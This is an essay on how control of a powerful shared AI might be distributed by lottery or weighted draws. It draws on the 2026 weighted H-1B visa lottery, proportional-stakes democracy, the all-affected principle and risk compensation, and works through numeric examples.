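Some people would give control to a small group they expect to use it well, whether or not its members helped to build the AI. One critic of CEV proposed starting with the wishes of Nobel Prize winners, excluding winners of the peace prize. Scanning a few brains is much easier than scanning billions, and nobody would have to deal with people who refused. A small group of similar people would also disagree less, so the AI would be more likely to reach a clear answer.

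The critic thought that scientists of this calibre were more likely than humanity at large to want something decent, and that their subtler values might otherwise get lost among cruder ones. Excluding everyone else seemed to the critic a small wrong compared with the good or harm the AI could do, especially as the group might later decide to include them. And every year careful developers spent on a harder design would give careless ones more time to build something dangerous. The critic admitted that humanity as a whole is a more natural group to agree on, and that a few laureates might all fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

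The point about time is a serious reason to use a small group, but not to fill it with distinguished people. Another reader replied that a lottery could choose the group. If organizers drew 1,000 people at random worldwide, those who held a view shared by 10 per cent of humanity would usually get between 8 and 12 per cent of the places. Readers also doubted that success in science is a sign of good character, and pointed out that CEV is already based on what people would want if they were cleverer. Without evidence that laureates are kinder than other people, the random sample seems better.

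### The H-1B lottery

In 2026, the United States began to weight its H-1B visa lottery by a rough measure of economic value. The visa lets employers hire foreign workers temporarily for jobs that require a specialized degree. The annual limit is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Employers apply for far more, and the government used to draw the winners with equal chances.

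The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) replaced this with a draw in which each worker gets one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with other wages for the same occupation in the same area. The table gives the department's projected chances, from TRAC's *Fundamental Changes to H-1B Visas* (2026). Under the old draw, everyone's chance was about 30 per cent.

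| Wage level | Approximate wage percentile | Entries | Projected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 17th | 1 | 15% |
| II | 34th | 2 | 31% |
| III | 50th | 3 | 46% |
| IV | 67th | 4 | 61% |

TRAC considers the projected effect too large because these projections treat four entries as exactly four times as good as one, although a worker's other three entries leave the draw when one wins. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026) simulates the new rule on the lotteries of 2021 to 2024. In the simulation, the lowest level's share of winners falls from 27 to 14 per cent, and the highest level's rises from 15.5 to 26 per cent. A worker at the highest level is therefore a little over three times as likely to win as one at the lowest.

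The department had tried in 2021 to fill the places strictly from the highest wage level down, but a court overturned that rule. It now says that ranking left little or no opportunity for workers at the lower levels, some of whom are highly skilled. Giving them a chance means that the winners' average pay is lower than under strict ranking. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model simulation, the average is $112,309 with equal chances, $121,863 with the new weights and $166,778 if the highest-paid applicants always win. The weighted draw achieves less than a fifth of the increase that ranking by pay would.

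Some critics called the rule a "pay-to-play" system that favours rich companies. The Department of Homeland Security replied that salary is generally a "reasonable proxy" for skill and that employers still have a chance at every wage level. EIG, a think tank, made the opposite complaint, that a worker with a $300,000 offer still could not be sure of a visa.

A bigger problem is that the wage levels are a poor measure of pay, let alone skill. They show how senior a job is within its occupation, as the Institute for Progress' *The "Wage Level" Mirage* (2025) explains, and some workers at the top level earn less than the median American. In a letter to the department, EIG (2025) gave the example of an exercise physiologist in Jacksonville, Florida, who would get four entries with a salary of $55,000. The salary needed for each level also depends on location. According to TRAC, a software developer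 reaches the top level with $156,998 in Dallas but needs $264,514 in San Jose. An employer could therefore improve a worker's chances and save money by moving the job to a lower-wage city before applying.

Employers can also raise wages to get more entries, but the number of visas stays the same. By the department's method, if a tenth of all applicants moved from the lowest level to the highest, the chance of selection would fall from 61 per cent to about 53 at the highest level, and from 15 to 13 at the lowest. The highest level's chance has to fall as more people reach it, though TRAC expects it to rise. If everyone reached the highest level, everyone's chance would return to 30 per cent. The government would not mind this competition, since higher wages are one of its aims, but in a draw for control of an AI, the same competition would be a race to build it.

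Preliminary results for 2026 fit the simulation fairly well. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that 17.7 per cent of winning applications were at the lowest wage level and 71.5 per cent of the winners had advanced American degrees, up from 57 per cent the year before. Applications fell by 38.5 per cent, from 343,981 to 211,600. The immigration agency said this showed that the days of abuse were over, according to the Miami Herald. But the government had also introduced a $100,000 fee for most workers hired from abroad, so the weights may not explain much of the fall.

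Weights of this kind are easier to justify for visas than for control of an AI. The government is choosing workers for what they will add to the economy, so it makes sense to favour those who seem likely to add most. The winners also gain no power over the losers. If a draw for control of an AI relied on a measure as crude as wage levels, the mistakes would matter far more.

### Power in proportion to stakes

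In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much difference the options make to their interests. On this view, equal votes are right only when people have equal stakes.

Suppose four neighbours must decide whether to cut down a tree. One of them, Ann, would gain 9 units of well-being from more light, and the other three would lose 2 each. With equal votes, the tree stays. If votes are proportional to stakes, Ann wins by 9 to 6, and the neighbours are 3 units better off in total. If people vote for their own interests, such a vote between two options always picks the one with the greater total benefit, because each person's vote is weighted by how much they stand to gain or lose.

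This argument favours a weighted vote over a weighted lottery. A random ballot with the same weights would give Ann a 60 per cent chance, and the neighbours would gain only 1.8 units on average. Someone who wanted a lottery would need another reason, such as Saunders's concern for minorities who keep losing.

Robert Goodin considers who should have a vote in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But who is affected can depend on what the voters decide. If a country may build a power station in one of two valleys, only one will have to live with it, and nobody knows which until after the vote. Goodin concludes that the principle must cover everyone whom any of the possible decisions might affect. For most decisions this includes a huge number of people,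 and for a powerful shared AI it includes everyone.

### Compensation for risk

Bostrom and colleagues also start from AI's effects on people who have no part in building it. They imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, its developers are exposing her to that danger without her consent. Fairness therefore requires that she get a reasonable share of the benefits if things go well. They generalize this as the Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people exposed to risks from others' activities. This is especially important when victims could not be compensated after the harm, for instance because they would be dead.

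Suppose the girl has a probability p of dying because of the AI, and the rest of her life is worth L to her. For her to be no worse off on average, the benefit she gets from the AI if she survives must be worth at least pL/(1 − p) to her. This is a nineteenth of L if the risk is 5 per cent, a quarter of L if it is 20 per cent, and all of L if it is 50 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that if developers have to pay for the risks they impose on others but get no credit for the benefits, they may give up work that would have done more good than harm.

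The argument is about benefits and does not extend easily to control. A one-in-eight-billion chance of controlling the AI would do almost nothing to compensate the girl. Even if control were worth a thousand lives to her, the chance would be worth about a ten-millionth of a life. Winning would also come too late to protect her from the AI's creation, because anyone who wins control of a working AI has already survived that. If the objection is that nobody asked her, she needs a say in whether to build the AI and how much danger to accept. A share of the benefits and strict limits on risk would do much more for her than a chance of control.

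### Who measures stakes

People who know that a bigger stake brings a bigger chance have an incentive to exaggerate theirs. If they could rate their own stakes from 1 to 10, nearly everyone would choose 10 and so have the same chance. Organizers could instead give each person 100 points to divide among many decisions, so that putting more on one means putting less on another. People could then have more influence on the decisions where they have more at stake, but everyone would have the same influence overall. This doesn't work when there is only one draw, because everyone would put all 100 points on it.

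An official could estimate people's stakes for them, but would need to decide what to count. Suppose a billionaire would lose $100 million from a decision and a family with $4,000 would lose $1,000. In dollars, the billionaire's stake is 100,000 times as large. But if well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a common assumption in economics, the family's stake is nearly three times the billionaire's. The official would also have to decide whether to count strong wishes about how other people live. These decisions would give the official a lot of power over the draw.

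Measuring stakes would matter less if a powerful AI made everyone's stakes equal. When everyone could die, or everyone could live in comfort for centuries, differences in income or occupation seem minor. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle would then give the same chances as equal personhood.

But even an AI that could reshape every life would not affect everyone equally on every question. Bostrom and colleagues note that superintelligent AI might soon make it possible to stop ageing, so some people's survival could depend on how fast it arrives. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk that the AI kills everyone from 10 per cent to 5, and that anyone who lives to see a safe AI will stop ageing. Without the delay, everyone alive now has a 90 per cent chance of being saved. With it, an 80-year-old who has a 30 per cent chance of living another ten years has a 28.5 per cent chance of being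 saved, while a 20-year-old who is almost certain to live that long has a chance of about 94 per cent. The 80-year-old's stake is about 15 times as large, so if weights were proportional to stakes, one such person would outweigh 14 young people who wanted to wait.

Many people would find that hard to accept, especially since an early disaster would also prevent future generations from existing. But it shows that people's stakes are likely to be more equal in control of the AI as a whole than in particular questions. If people held a separate draw for each question, as they might to avoid giving one winner everything, they would have to measure their stakes in each one.

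### Three groups compared

Suppose 100 people in three groups hold a draw for control of a shared AI. The groups have 70, 20 and 10 members, and made 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the contributions. Each member of the smallest group has four times as much at stake as anyone else. The groups' total stakes are therefore 70, 20 and 40, out of 130.

| | Group of 70 | Group of 20 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
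| Contribution | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Stake per person | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Chance by persons | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance by contribution | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance by stakes | 54% | 15% | 31% |

Weighting chances by contribution gives each member of the smallest group 42 times the chance of a member of the largest, while weighting them by stakes makes the difference fourfold. The middle group does best by contribution and worst by stakes.

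The groups could vote on which of these weights to use, but they would first have to decide how to weight the vote. If everyone has one vote and wants the best chance for their own group, equal chances for persons beat contribution by 70 to 30 and stakes by 90 to 10. If votes are proportional to contribution, contribution beats each of the others by 90 to 10. If votes are proportional to stakes, equal chances for persons win again, by 54 to 46 against contribution and 69 to 31 against stakes. If each member of the smallest group had six times as much at stake instead of four times, the two smaller groups would have 53 per cent of those votes and would choose contribution.
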